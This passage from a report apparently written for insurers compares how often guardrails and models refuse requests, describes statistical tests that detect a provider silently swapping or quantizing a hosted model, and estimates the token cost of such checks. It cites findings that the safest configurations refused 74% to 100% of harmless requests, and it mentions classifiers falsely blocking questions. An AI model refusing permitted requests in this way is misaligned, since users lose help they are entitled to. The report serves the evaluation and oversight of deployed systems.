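| What the guardrail received | Blocks | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder without the request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The text as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| A plain version of the request, supplied by the evaluator | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

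The 99% figure was measured on the evaluator's plain version of the text, which a guardrail in a running system does not receive. With the text as sent, the model accounted for more of the refusals than the guardrail did. In another comparison, one guardrail and its model together refused 100 of 100 prompts, and a different guardrail with the same model refused 91. Although the totals were similar, the first guardrail had blocked 99 of the prompts itself and the second had blocked none.

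The share shows which component refused, but it doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues compared the same models with and without the guardrail, giving the guardrail the text as sent. The guardrail reduced the share of harmful answers by 9 to 20 percentage points, and the reduction was statistically significant in three of four cases. They also warn that any system can look safe by refusing everything. Among the Gemini models they tested, the configuration with the best safety figure refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

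The insurer can do this count for a guardrail it installs itself, because it knows the exact refusal text, but generally not for the developer's own safeguards. The count matters when the developer changes the model, because if most refusals came from the old model's training, the same guardrail may protect a new model much less well.

### Detecting a changed model

A provider can change a hosted model without notice. To save money, it may quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer bits, or replace it with a smaller one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) detects such changes by comparing samples of text with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets that is also used to compare windows of images.

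The observer chooses 20 to 25 fixed prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each, both from the provider and from a reference. The reference for an open-weight model is a copy running on trusted hardware, while for a closed model it can be a set of answers collected earlier. The observer does not need a normal range of inputs, because the prompts are fixed and changes in what customers ask cannot affect the result. The answers are also independent draws, so the permutation test is better justified here than for successive frames from a car.

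The kernel compares only answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token,

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

where L is the maximum length. If every word is one token, "30 days from the theft" and "30 days after the theft" agree at four of five positions. "Within 30 days of theft" agrees with the first of these at only one position, although it means the same. The test is thus sensitive to wording, which is useful here because a modified model may word its answers differently before it gets any of them wrong.

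In simulations with a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so that the text can be recognised later. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning, or additional training, in more than half of cases after 42 training steps, even when the training text was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it detected some replacements only about 75% of the time.

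Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some as much as a completely different model would. Each test cost from under a cent to 93 cents. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested. All of Together AI's services passed.

A difference is not necessarily harmful. On programming tasks, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. A detected difference is therefore a reason for the insurer to check its model again, but it does not show whether the answers have become worse.

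*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) repeated the test with less success. For smaller models that had been quantized, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which a test with a 5% false alarm rate would achieve by chance. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, and concluded that such tests cannot be fully trusted. An alarm caused by different software is correct, because the software has changed the probabilities of the answers, but it is unhelpful to a customer who wants to know whether the provider has switched models. Comparing a service's answers with its own earlier ones avoids differences that were there from the start, though a software update can still trigger an alarm.

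Later tests use far fewer tokens. In 2025, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues proposed requesting a single token and tracking its log-probability over repeated queries. They report that this detects even one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only if the interface returns log-probabilities. In 2026 they described a version for interfaces that return only text. This version involves finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model then visibly changes how often each one appears. They report a 30-fold saving.

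### What the tokens cost

Providers charge for the tokens in the prompt and, at a higher price, for those in the answer. If an observer sends Q queries with n_in prompt tokens and n_out answer tokens, at prices c_in and c_out, it pays

$$Q\,(n_{in}\,c_{in} + n_{out}\,c_{out}) .$$

Suppose each of the insurer's prompts has 4,000 tokens, including 20 passages of 190 tokens each, and each answer has 200 tokens. An answer token costs five times as much as a prompt token. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the beginning of a prompt if it has recently processed the same text. The following table gives the cost of each check as a multiple of the original answer's cost.

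| Check | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to assess the finished conversation in ten tokens | 0.1 |
| Five paraphrases of a question at the end of the prompt | 1.4 |
| Ten more answers to the same prompt | 2.8 |
| Ten more answers without the discount | 10 |
| Removing each of the 20 passages once | Up to 19 |

Removing passages is expensive because each removal changes the text that follows, and the discount applies only to the text before the change. Drawing ten answers for each version, as in the flooded cellar example, would raise the extra cost from 19 to about 69 times the cost of the original answer. The increase is less than tenfold because nine of the ten draws reuse a prompt that the provider has just processed, so they get the discount. The insurer can reduce all of these figures by asking for a one-word answer.

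Judging the answers also costs money. A prompted large model is convenient, but a small classifier can be far cheaper. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared the two for sorting refusals by their reasons. A thousand classifications cost about $10 with GPT-4o and half a cent with a small classifier on rented hardware, and the small classifier agreed with human judges about as well as large models did.

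False refusals can make an observer more expensive to run. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users pay for some requests that a classifier blocks before Claude has written anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier. Users also pay for requests blocked this way by the classifier against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives the distillation classifier's false positive rate as less than 0.1%. If a health insurer's customer asks about a virus and the biology classifier blocks the question, an observer that repeats it ten times may be charged for ten prompts and have no answers to compare.
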